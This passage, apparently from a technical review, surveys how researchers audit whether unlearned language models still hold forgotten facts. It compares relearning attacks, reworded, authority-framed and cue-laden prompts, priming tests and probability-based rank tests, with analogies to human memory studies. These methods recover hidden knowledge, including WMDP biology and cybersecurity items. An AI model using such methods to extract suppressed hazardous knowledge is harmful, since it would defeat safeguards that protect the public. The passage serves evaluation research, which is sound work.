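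The researchers tried only one fine-tuned data set, and the result on it has already reversed once. In an earlier version of the data set, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on T brought back the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to remove the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for models unlearned with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers. The researchers do not explain why so few duplicates made such a difference.

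Deeb and Roger used the same data set to check that retraining on T can recover knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still contained all of them. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set to make the hiding as specific as possible. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83%. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, and recovered the knowledge after trying more learning rates and training lengths.

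### Recovery from loosely related text

An attacker does not need a random sample of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained models on text that was related to the forgotten material but did not contain the answers they tested. This is called benign relearning because each piece of retraining text can be harmless in itself.

One experiment used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors. The model was then retrained on some of the forgotten questions and answers, leaving out everything that mentioned one chosen book by each author. For Basil, one of the ten, the retraining text mentioned only the book *Promise by the Seine*. When asked to continue a list of Basil's famous books after that title, the unlearned model had written "Tensor Law", but the retrained model wrote the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan".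 A model that had never read about Basil would be unlikely to produce this invented title by chance, so the recovery is convincing even without such a model for comparison.

They did the same with Harry Potter, removing every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the retraining text and then testing whether the model could produce her name. In both experiments, more than 70% of the attempts succeeded after light unlearning, and fewer did after heavier unlearning. On TOFU, success declined after about 40 steps of retraining, much as the revival in Harvey and Stone's networks faded when training on the new task continued. An auditor who tests only at the end of retraining can therefore miss facts that came back earlier and disappeared again.

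Hu and colleagues' experiment on WMDP is harder to interpret. They collected public articles related to 15 of the questions, had GPT write paragraphs of general knowledge from them, and retrained models on those paragraphs. GPT-4 then scored the models' free-form answers to 70 questions. One answer about influenza scored 8 before unlearning, 1 after it and 8 after retraining. But the score measured an answer's relevance to the question, and the unlearned model's answer was a string of broken words, so retraining could have raised the score just by restoring fluent sentences about influenza.

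*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that related topics had much less of an advantage in bringing back forgotten facts than they appeared to have in BLUR, a 2025 benchmark. BLUR's more relevant texts were also more numerous, so models trained on them for longer, and most of the advantage disappeared when training was equal. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did. The paper favours shared sentence structure as the explanation for why forgotten facts return.

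The researchers then used TOFU to separate the effect of a question's topic from that of its structure. The forgotten facts were authors' full names, and each question gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set asked the same question about other authors. Another asked different questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about other authors quickly brought back the forgotten names, but retraining on the different questions about Basil never did, even though only those contained his full name.

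They found the reason by measuring the loss separately on the stock phrase that begins each answer ("The full name of the fictitious author is") and on the name itself. As unlearning went on, the loss grew faster on the stock phrase than on the name. The model had mainly lost the ability to begin the sentence, so once retraining on other authors restored the beginning, it could produce the name again.

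If this is right, a developer can prevent this recovery by varying the wording of the unlearning text. When the researchers paraphrased the forgotten questions before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 or more unlearning steps. The model also kept much more of what it knew about the retained authors. But varied wording may not be enough for facts learned in original training. Deeb and Roger's unlearning text stated each fact in several ways, and retraining on T still restored V.

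### Dominant components and distance

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause inside the model. They collected its activations on forgotten text and split the variation in them into directions called principal components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and reflect what many texts have in common, while the many minor components carry details specific to particular texts. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

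With a linear approximation, they derived how much of the change in one component retraining should reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that component, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change in a dominant component, it reverses only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. This is the two-weight example again on a larger scale. Facts in T and V share the dominant directions, so correcting the model on T also corrects it on V.

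Xiao and colleagues then designed an unlearning method that ignores the dominant components. It worked best with an existing method that makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original outputs, and with a filter by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from each weight update. Xiao's group repeated Deeb and Roger's test with 80% of the questions in T. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

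| Questions | Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | On V after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Cybersecurity | Minor components | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Biology | Minor components | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Years | Minor components | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

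RMU mostly hid the facts, as in the earlier experiments. With the new method, retraining recovered very little, and the models stayed within about 1.5 points of the original on a general exam, whereas RMU lowered their scores by 8 to 20 points. Excluding the dominant components in particular seems to matter. When the researchers excluded the same number of middling or random directions instead, accuracy on V after retraining was higher, at about 37% for cybersecurity.

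However, these results do not establish that the new method removed the facts. Deeb and Roger had pointed out that their test would miss a method that hides each fact in a separate place, because retraining on T would then uncover the facts in T but not those in V. A method that works on details specific to each text might hide facts this way. An auditor could check by running the "florist" and "baker" comparison on facts in V.

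In image classifiers, how far unlearning moves the weights also seems to matter. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made classifiers forget particular training images. Accuracy on those images fell to about 50%, the same as for a classifier that had never seen them. They then fine-tuned the models on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images returned to nearly 100%, while the classifier that had never seen them stayed at 50%.

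The straight-line distance between a classifier's weights before and after unlearning predicted how well it resisted this recovery. So did linear mode connectivity, which tests whether networks with weights partway along that line still work well. In Stone and Jupp's linear networks, the share of error that relearning removes does not depend on how far the weights have drifted, so distance must matter for some other reason. Perhaps retraining cannot easily reverse unlearning once the weights have moved far enough. Xu and colleagues found that shifts in activations predicted recovery in language models, which fits this explanation, but a large shift can also mean that the model suffered general damage.

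### Could the retraining have taught the answers?

Retraining on T could raise accuracy on V without any residual knowledge if the facts in T revealed those in V or taught the model to guess better. Stone and Jupp faced the same problem in theory. If both sets of associations follow one smooth rule, a network that learns enough of one set will do well on the other, whether or not it had learned the other set before. They ruled this out by pairing inputs with random targets, so that neither set contains information about the other.

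Random Birthdays does the same for language models, and the never-taught model's best score of 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, confirms that it works. Some of the difference is probably luck, since the researchers tried six learning rates, tested after each of six passes, and reported the highest score. An auditor who picks the unlearned model's best result this way has to do the same for the reference model.

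Nobody has a version of Llama that never read about the 20th century, so the results on Years are more open to doubt. One question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. A model that had completely lost this date could infer it if it retained the fact that Franco died in 1975. Retraining would then have revived a related fact and the habit of answering, but not the forgotten date. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact that a model can infer from retained knowledge is not a fair test of removal.

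The model might also learn a pattern in the answer choices. For Juan Carlos, the wrong choices are 1971, 1973 and 1978, and the right year falls between them. If the right answer were always one of the middle two years, a model that learned this from T would score 50% on V without knowing any history. Even that could not explain the 64.3% that Xiao and colleagues found after RMU.

Their other results on Years provide a better check. When they retrained the models that had unlearned through minor components, again on T, those models scored only 30.9% on V. The retraining data alone therefore cannot have taught these models much about V, and it would be surprising if the same kind of data had taught the RMU models far more. The control is imperfect because the new method might have made the models worse at learning anything about dates, though their scores on the general exam had hardly changed.

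A model may also have known an answer all along and needed only a reminder of how to answer four-choice questions. Its correct answers would still be evidence of residual knowledge, because the format doesn't reveal which of four arbitrary years is correct. If the model then picks the right ones, that information was still in its weights. To test whether T works better than unrelated questions in the same format, one copy can be retrained on T and another on new facts, as in the control condition of the keyboard experiment. If both recover V equally well, the retraining has probably repaired a general ability, but the knowledge of V was there in either case.

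The best protection is to give the same retraining to a reference model that was never taught the facts, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with images. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does the same with knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" as relations between lists of numbers. It fine-tunes the unlearned model on data containing none of the forgotten facts, then scores the difference between that model and one retrained without those facts and given the same fine-tuning. For a language model, suppose accuracy on the tested facts V rises from 28% to 60% in the unlearned model and from 25% to 31% in the reference. The relearning gain is then 32 − 6 = 26 percentage points, which cannot be explained by format tricks or inference from the retraining facts T.

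When no such reference exists, an auditor can add questions about events after the model's training data ended. The answers are not in that data, so any rise in accuracy on these questions after retraining on T measures how much the model has improved at guessing. This control does not detect facts that the model infers from retained knowledge, because the training data contains nothing about the surrounding events either. To rule out such inference, the auditor has to choose facts that nothing else in the training data implies, which is easy for a random birth year and much harder for virology.

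## Priming, cues and completion tests

Retraining changes a model's weights, so the auditor has to work out what the retraining itself taught. Tests that change only the input avoid this problem. The auditor can reword the question, add a cue, give the model a sentence to finish, or mention an author the model was meant to forget and measure the effect on other words. Psychologists have long used such tests, and they found early on that an indirect test can become a direct one without the experimenter noticing.

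### Deliberate recall during an indirect test

Graf, Squire and Mandler's experiment with amnesic patients exposed a problem that psychologists call contamination. A healthy person can use word stems as hints to recall the list deliberately, and the experimenter then counts that recall as priming.

In 1989 Schacter, Bowers and Booker proposed a check for deliberate recall called the retrieval intentionality criterion. As in Graf's experiment, some people use the stems to remember words from the list and others write whatever comes to mind. The experimenter also varies something that should affect deliberate recall, such as whether people thought about each word's meaning when they studied it. If it affects only the people trying to remember, the others cannot have relied much on deliberate recall. The criterion tests for intention rather than awareness, so somebody who completes "tab" as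 "table" without trying to remember may still realise a moment later that it was on the list.

Jacoby (1991) assumed instead that most memory tests mix deliberate recollection with automatic influence, and tried to estimate both. In the version of his process dissociation procedure that uses stems, people complete some stems with a studied word if they can and otherwise with the first word that comes to mind. This is the inclusion condition. In the exclusion condition, they must complete the stems with words that were not on the list. If R is the probability that a person recollects the studied word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically, the chances of writing it are

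inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R).

Subtracting the second from the first gives R. If people write studied words for 60% of the stems under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, R is 0.3 and A is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Some of that 0.43 does not come from studying the list, because people would complete some stems with those words anyway. If people who never studied the words write them for 35% of the stems, studying the list added only about 8 percentage points to A.

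The equations assume that recollection and automatic influence are independent, so that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. Critics dispute this assumption. If every recollected word would also have come to mind automatically, the inclusion score equals A, so A is 0.6. If no recollected word would have, the exclusion score equals A, so A is 0.3. R is 0.3 under all three assumptions, but A ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and the right value cannot be determined from the two scores.

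### Suppressing a memory can also weaken priming

Posthypnotic amnesia usually leaves priming intact, but deliberately trying to keep a memory out of mind may not. Psychologists study this with the think/no-think procedure. People first learn pairs such as "ordeal–roach" until the first word brings back the second. The experimenter then repeatedly shows the first words of some pairs. People recall the partner each time for some of these words, and for the others they look at the word and try to stop the partner from entering their mind. Baseline pairs do not appear in this phase.

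In *Suppressing unwanted memories reduces their unconscious influence via targeted cortical inhibition*, Gagnepain, Henson and Anderson (2014) had 24 people study words paired with photographs of objects, such as "duty" with binoculars, and then suppress their memories of some of the objects. The participants then watched objects emerge slowly from visual noise and pressed a button when they could identify each one. They took 2,482 milliseconds on average for new objects, 2,249 for baseline objects (studied but not suppressed) and 2,310 for suppressed ones. Suppression therefore cut the benefit of having studied an object by about a quarter, from 233 milliseconds to 172. Brain areas that process objects also responded more strongly to suppressed objects than to baseline ones, which is closer to how they respond to new objects.

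Two experiments on the meaning of words found a larger effect. Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy (2018), in *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory*, had 40 students answer questions such as whether cider is a beverage. The students answered faster about words they had studied, but suppression eliminated this advantage. However, the test displayed the studied words, so suppression may have worked by weakening the students' recognition of them.

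Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, designed a test that better hid the connection between the tasks. People learned pairs such as "nylon–tape" and suppressed some of them. They then solved word puzzles in what they thought was a separate experiment on creativity, such as finding the word that links "measure", "worm" and "video" ("tape"). People normally find a solution more easily if they have studied the word. Suppression abolished this benefit, even among people who reported no awareness that the tasks were related. In a second experiment, the researchers told some people to use their memory of the studied words to solve the puzzles, and for them the effect of suppression disappeared. By the reasoning behind the intentionality criterion, if covert recall had caused the original effect, suppression should have mattered at least as much when people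 recalled the words deliberately.

The effect does not appear on every test. *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, a review by Hu, Bergström and colleagues (2017), describes reductions on tests of free association, picture identification and memory for a staged theft. It also describes one study that found no effect on memory for the visual form of words.

Suppression reduces recall only modestly. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, people recalled 89.7% of the words they had suppressed and 95% of the baseline words. The materials differed from those in the priming experiments, but together the results suggest that priming can vanish for words that most people could still recall if asked. Amnesia shows the opposite pattern, in which recall is lost but priming remains. Neither the absence of priming nor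 the absence of recall therefore proves that a memory is gone.

### Rewording, reversing and combining questions

Language models do not intentionally recall facts, so contamination in the psychologists' sense does not arise. An auditor still has to decide whether an input is a request for the forgotten fact, and many tests of supposedly hidden knowledge are rewordings of that request.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on what they call implicit knowledge. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. The researchers would then ask the question in four other ways:

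- They reword it.
- They call Charles by another name, Charles Philip Arthur George.
- They reverse it and ask who William's father is.
- They ask a one-hop question, such as when Charles's son has his birthday.

The first two are direct tests. The reversed question is also direct because it asks about the same relation in the opposite direction, although it includes the forgotten answer as a cue. Only the one-hop question is indirect. It asks for a date, and the model's answer should depend on whether it still connects Charles with William.

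The scores below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), which covered 13 methods. As in Lu's relearning experiment, they measure word overlap with the correct answer, here as a percentage for replies from Llama 2 7B. The TOFU questions are about ten invented authors, and the others come from ZsRE, a set of questions about real people and things. Who's Harry Potter is an unlearning method that shifts the model's output away from that of a copy overtrained on the forget set.

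| Questions | Never-taught reference | Gradient difference | NPO | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, original wording | 40 | 75 | 71 | 97 |
| TOFU, reworded | 36 | 46 | 47 | 51 |
| ZsRE, other name | 50 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| ZsRE, reversed | 50 | 89 | 85 | 97 |
| ZsRE, one-hop | 49 | 92 | 99 | 99 |

The unlearned models did much better on TOFU with the original wording than with the new one, so these scores do not really support the researchers' conclusion that unlearning typically erases only the exact wording and leaves paraphrases intact. Who's Harry Potter had hardly any effect on the TOFU facts, so its scores approximate those of a model that remembers everything. On that scale, gradient difference leaves the model 62% of the way from the reference to full knowledge in the original wording and 70% in the new wording. The main finding is that the methods removed little knowledge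 in either wording. On questions about Harry Potter, most of the unlearned Llama models still scored above 90 in the original wording.

The ZsRE scores are far above the reference model's, so the models clearly kept a lot of information. The reference model's fine-tuning left out the forget set, but it still scores about 50, partly because Llama's pretraining data already covered the British royal family. A high one-hop score shows hidden knowledge only if the same model fails the original question about the same fact.

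The paper's own method, PERMU, adds noise to the model's internal representation of a name and trains the model to answer as it does when it cannot recognise that name. PERMU lowered the reworded TOFU score to 29, below the reference, but the one-hop score was still 86.

They also give an example that looks like a dissociation. A model unlearned with another method said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was known for travelogues. When they asked which genre he was "best recognized" for, it gave the true answer, French literature. But they were looking for a fact that the model got wrong in one wording and right in another, and regression to the mean would produce some examples like this even if the new wording were no easier.

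For one-hop questions, the auditor should ask for William's birthday separately, because a model that doesn't know it will fail the one-hop question whatever it remembers about Charles. A model could also answer without the forgotten link if its training data included a sentence that gives the birthday of Charles's son without naming William. If the test uses invented authors, the auditor can make sure that no such sentence exists. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model may know both links and still not combine them.

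Translation is another direct test. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), disrupting a small model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France also disrupted English rewordings of the fact. About half of the effect carried over to languages with similar words, but little reached Russian or Portuguese. A fact unlearned only in English may therefore still be available in Russian. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the prompt format recovers answers after some unlearning methods but not others. It also reports that the accuracy of a model's replies closely follows the accuracy of the probabilities it gives to the answer options.

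### Persuasive framing and extra names

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 300 questions about Harry Potter and 300 about United States senators in three tones: an emotional appeal, a piece of reasoning, and a request that invokes authority, for example by addressing the model as a records official at Hogwarts. They put these questions to four models that had been unlearned either with a version of Who's Harry Potter that retrains a model to give generic answers, or with gradient ascent and a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text.

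The authority version produced more correct answers than the plain question in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and topic. For instance, it raised accuracy from 9% to 25.3% when Llama 2 7B had unlearned Harry Potter through gradient ascent. All the versions are direct tests because each asks for the fact.

The rewritten questions also tended to name more people and places, which can serve as cues, so the tone may not have caused the improvement. Shah and colleagues measured these cues with a graph that connects names appearing together in the source text. Each name in a question adds 0.85^h to the question's score, where h is the number of steps in the graph from that name to the nearest main character or leading senator. Authority questions had the highest average score, but in a regression that held the score constant, authority framing slightly lowered the chance of a correct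 answer.

The researchers then changed the names directly, making low-scoring questions more specific by, for example, replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. In models unlearned with Who's Harry Potter, accuracy rose from 11% to 69%. Making high-scoring questions less specific lowered accuracy from 74% to 12%. Cues have a large effect, but a more specific question is also easier for a model that was never taught the material. We can't tell how much of the increase comes from forgotten knowledge without the reference model's scores on both versions, just as word-fragment tests need scores from people who never studied the words.

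Gradient ascent gave the opposite results. Adding names lowered accuracy from 13% to 4%, and removing them raised it from 37% to 62%. Shah and colleagues argue that gradient ascent does the most damage to facts with many connections, because such facts share weights with many others in the forget set. Their data do not fit this explanation well. If well-connected questions suffer most, they should have started with lower accuracy, but they started at 37% and the less connected ones at 13%. The authority questions, which contained more names, also raised accuracy in all eight combinations that used gradient ascent.

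### Completion tests and deleted database entries

In a completion test, the model continues a sentence. "Basil's father worked as a" tests directly for one fact, while a sentence that only mentions Basil is more open-ended. Open-ended completions are hard to score without a reference model. In *OBLIVIATE* (2025), models often produced related content when they continued sentences from TOFU, and so did a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Related content alone is therefore not evidence of residual knowledge. *OBLIVIATE* instead treats it as a defect of the reference model and prefers its own method, which gives blank replies, but an investigator can infer from a blank reply which names the developer wanted to remove.

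In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) audited a different kind of model. It was trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights, so that facts can be removed by deleting their entries. They deleted facts together with all their aliases and tested each one with six kinds of prompt, including plain questions, sentences with a gap and sentences to continue. They ran every prompt with the database intact, with the entry deleted, and with the entry deleted and the lookup switched off.

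With the database lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests. With it on, the share ranged from 0.7% for the model's published database to 13.6% for a database that the researchers had filled with near-duplicates. A near-duplicate can still supply a deleted answer. If someone deletes the entry that gives Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States, another entry may still give it as the seat of government. The type of prompt made less difference. Completion prompts were no better than plain questions at finding deleted answers, which the model gave for an average of 6.1% of sentences with a gap and 9.9% of plain questions.

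Like process dissociation, this audit separates two routes to an answer, but Raeesi and Roed could switch one route off and measure the other without assuming that the two are independent. All six prompts are still direct tests. Because the model had learned to look facts up, it might fail to state a fact that is in its weights when it has nothing to look up. Raeesi and Roed did not retrain the model to test this possibility. The low rate is not evidence for or against residual knowledge in ordinary unlearned models, which keep their facts in their weights.

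### Priming by newly learned facts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, measured something closer to priming in people. They used Google's Gemini model to write 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords, and trained language models on them one at a time. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model was more likely to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, skin and polluted water, although the text mentions none of them.

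For each text, they calculated

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after learning / probability before learning),

where the average runs over unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". A score of 1 means that learning the text made no difference. The test is truly indirect, since no sentence asks about joy.

The probability the model gave the keyword when it first read the text predicted priming. If that probability was below about one in a thousand, learning the text usually caused priming, and above that level it caused very little. Three presentations of the text were enough to produce this pattern. The effect was much weaker in sentences on another theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

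Sun and colleagues also tried discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes in each training step. Google's PaLM 2 learned the texts about as well as before, but its median priming score fell by 96%. Priming also fell sharply in Gemma and Llama. This result matters more for unlearning than the first because it means a model can readily complete a fact yet show almost no priming from it, much as people lose the priming for words they can probably still recall.

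Sun and colleagues studied newly learned facts and did not test unlearning. An audit could use their score with one change, dividing the unlearned model's probability by the reference model's instead of comparing one model before and after learning. If "florist" is still unusually likely in sentences about other people's jobs, some trace of the forget set remains, although that trace may not connect the word to Basil.

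### A priming test for an unlearned model

To connect the trace with Basil, the auditor can use his name as the prime and a word related to the forgotten fact, such as "flowers", as the target. "Flowers" is a better target than "florist" because gradient difference and NPO lower the probability of the answer's own words but may not affect related words. The auditor places the name in a sentence unrelated to parents or jobs, such as "In the photograph, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is standing next to some", and records the log-probability of "flowers" as the next word.

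The auditor then replaces Basil with control names. The best controls are other forgotten authors with names of similar length and origin, whose facts have no connection with flowers. Brand-new names would be worse because unlearning may leave a model less certain whenever a forgotten name appears, which raises the probability of most unlikely words, and a new name would not have this effect. Finally, the auditor runs the same tests on the never-taught reference, because basil is also a herb and even a model that knows nothing about this author may expect words about plants near his name.

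The following numbers are invented. They are average log-probabilities of "flowers", in nats.

| Model | After Basil's name | After control names | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | −3.2 | −4.9 | 1.7 |
| Unlearned | −4.1 | −4.9 | 0.8 |
| Never-taught reference | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.3 |

Priming is the first column of numbers minus the second. The result of the test is the difference between two such differences:

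(−4.1 + 4.9) − (−4.7 + 5.0) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 nats.

In this example, Basil's name makes "flowers" about 1.65 times as likely as it would if the unlearned model had only the reference's associations. The original model's priming exceeds the reference's by 1.4 nats, so the test can detect the fact when the model certainly holds it. If the original model had shown no more priming than the reference, a null result after unlearning would be uninformative. As with savings, the ratio of 0.5 to 1.4 does not mean that 36% of the fact survived.

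A result from one author is weak evidence, so the auditor should repeat the test with every forgotten author and use the authors as controls for each other, like the balanced word lists in Tulving's experiment. If another author's mother was a baker, "bread" should be more likely after that author's name than after Basil's. Each author, rather than each sentence, counts as an independent case. If the result varies between 20 authors with a standard deviation of 1 nat (another invented figure), the standard error is 0.22 nats, and an average of 0.5 nats would be a little over twice that.

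A reliably negative result would also show that information remains, as with any over-suppressed answer. A positive result could reflect only a loose link between Basil and flowers. To test for this, the auditor could compare sentences in which Basil's father stands next to something with sentences in which his mother does. Stronger priming for the father would suggest that the model retains information about which parent worked with flowers.

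The auditor could also borrow Jacoby's exclusion condition and ask the model to name any job except the one Basil's father had. A model that still holds the fact could avoid "florist", whereas the reference has no information about which job to avoid. Unlearning alone may make "florist" rare, so the auditor should measure how much the instruction lowers its probability compared with a request to name any job, again relative to the same change in the reference. The auditor would first have to use retained authors to check that the model can follow such an instruction.

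## The probability a model gives to forgotten answers

A priming test measures the probability of words related to a forgotten fact, such as "flowers". An auditor can also measure the probability of the forgotten answer itself, by adding "florist" to a question about Basil's father and reading its log-probability, so the model never has to produce the word. This log-probability is the closest thing a language model has to the fluency that Jacoby and Dallas measured in people.

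The probability a model gives to forgotten answers means little unless it is compared with the probability from a model that was never taught them. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measured the average probability that a small Llama model gave to the words that carry the facts in TOFU's answers.

| Share of authors to forget | Original model | Never-taught reference | After gradient ascent |
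|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The reference model was not trained on text about the authors, yet it gives these words a probability of about 0.4, probably because TOFU's questions and usual answer style make many of them easy to guess. Gradient ascent left the answers too probable with the largest forget set and too improbable with the smaller ones. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, calls these errors under-unlearning and over-unlearning and treats both as leaks. If a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model, an unusually high or low loss on that record can reveal that the patient was in the data and therefore had the disease.

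The auditor also has to choose which tokens to score. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that solved fewer problems after gradient ascent. The log-probability of the worked solutions fell by 0.14 nats per token, but the log-probability of the final answers rose by almost 1 nat. The researchers presumably scored each answer after the correct working, which nearly reveals it. For Basil's father, the auditor should score only "florist", not the stock phrase before it, because gradient ascent can suppress the phrase more than the fact.

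### Text that a model seems to have forgotten

A model's probabilities can reveal memorized text that doesn't appear in its replies, even when nobody has tried to remove anything. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that appeared only once in the original training of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They chose passages that are hard to compress, because repetitive text is easy to guess. They gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens.

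Some passages needed more than 50 corrections at one point in training and fewer than ten later on, although the model had not read them again. To check whether these passages had been in the weights all along, the researchers added a little random noise to every weight of the earlier model, repeated this 200 times, and kept the best continuation. This recovered the passages that would later reappear, but not those the model had read and never reproduced, or those it had not yet read. Keeping the best of 200 attempts makes any result look better, but the researchers did the same for the unread passages.

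Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not recover the hidden passages, yet the model's loss on them was much lower than on other passages. Both findings can hold because a long continuation can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is likely. If the loss averages 0.5 nats per token, a 64-token continuation has a probability of e^−32, or about one in 80 trillion, so sampling is very unlikely to produce it.

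Duan and colleagues selected these passages because they reappeared later, so it is unclear how many an auditor could have identified in advance from their loss. The low loss may also disappear after deliberate unlearning, because gradient difference and NPO raise it directly.

### Facts that survive in other wordings

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, looked for answers that remain too probable after unlearning. They taught small open models eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, and built the never-taught reference by repeating the training without the four to forget. They used nine models from five families, with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 cases. From these they produced 820 unlearned models using gradient ascent, NPO and three methods that try to restore the model's earlier state.

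Evaluators often check whether an unlearned model gives the forgotten answers the same probabilities as a reference model that never learned them, using the same wordings as in training. Yang and Yeung also tested paraphrases that had appeared in neither the teaching nor the unlearning. On these paraphrases, the models that did well on the usual check had a loss 2.82 nats below the reference model's (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which means they gave the answers about 17 times the probability. These models still held information about the facts, and the unlearning had hidden it only in the wordings it covered.

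The reference is only one of many models that retraining could have produced. For one case per family, Yang and Yeung trained the reference three times independently. In a typical family, 90% of the differences between runs in the loss on a single fact were no larger than 0.93 nats. In the noisiest family, that limit was 2.92 nats. A gap of half a nat on one fact is therefore not evidence of residual knowledge, and an auditor who has enough compute should train more than one reference.

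### A rank test with facts nobody taught

Most developers have no reference at all. Yang and Yeung's alternative is to compare the forgotten facts with fresh invented facts of the same kind, which no model was ever taught. For every fact, they calculate

change = loss in the unlearned model − loss in the base model,

where the base model is the one that existed before any of the teaching. Suppose that the base model has a loss of 9.0 nats on a forgotten fact and 8.0 on a fresh one, and the unlearned model has losses of 6.5 and 8.3. The changes are −2.5 and +0.3, so the forgotten fact has become easier and the fresh one slightly harder. Subtracting the base model's loss allows for the fact that some answers are easier to guess than others. Scoring both facts with the same unlearned model allows for general damage, which should affect both.

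The test ranks the changes for all m forgotten facts and n fresh facts together and checks whether the forgotten ones sit lower than chance would explain. If the model holds no information about either kind, each way of distributing the ranks is equally likely. There are C(m + n, m) ways, the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. In the most incriminating result, all the forgotten facts rank lowest, which has a probability of 1/C(m + n, m). An auditor who tests K models at once, with an overall false-alarm rate of α, must correct for the number of tests. The correction that Yang and Yeung use requires the strongest result to have a probability of at most α/K. The test therefore cannot reject any model unless

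C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α.

Four forgotten facts and four fresh ones can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. With up to 20 models per case and an α of 0.05, Yang and Yeung needed at least 400 ways, so this version of the test could not have rejected any of the 820 models, regardless of how much knowledge they retained. With 16 fresh facts the number rises to 4,845, and the test rejected 498 models. Adding fresh facts takes only the computing time to score them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training under study. An auditor with a single model needs only 20 ways, which three facts of each kind provide, but such a small test would detect only a perfect separation between the two kinds.

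On paraphrases that Yang and Yeung had set aside, the larger test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model, which was never taught the facts, in 44. But a model that passes may still hold some of the facts. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were close enough to the level of a never-taught model to count as equivalent, given the typical noise in retraining.

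The test fails on TOFU because the answers are too easy to guess. A reference model never trained on the forgotten authors has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about them, compared with about 8 on questions about newly invented facts. Every unlearned model therefore appears to retain knowledge of the authors, and the test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. Newly invented facts can replace such a reference model only if the retained data do not help a model guess the forgotten answers.

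To find out whether they do, Yang and Yeung suggest that the auditor put the relevant retained evidence in the base model's prompt and measure how far its loss on the forgotten fact still exceeds the original model's. In an experiment that varied how easily a model could infer the facts, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the gap measured using real references.

### Answers that become too improbable

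Kaleem found errors in the opposite direction. The experiment used 156 invented people, each assigned one of 12 birth cities. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of 108 people, then made the models forget the cities of 48 of those 108. The models were never taught about the remaining 48 people, who served as controls.

The never-taught reference gave the true cities of the forgotten people an average log-probability of −9.0 nats in GPT-2 and −11.4 in Qwen3. An even guess among 12 cities would give −2.5. The reference had probably learned to assign a very high probability to one city for any new name, which left very little for the others. Without the reference for comparison, an auditor might have mistaken −9 nats for a sign of suppression.

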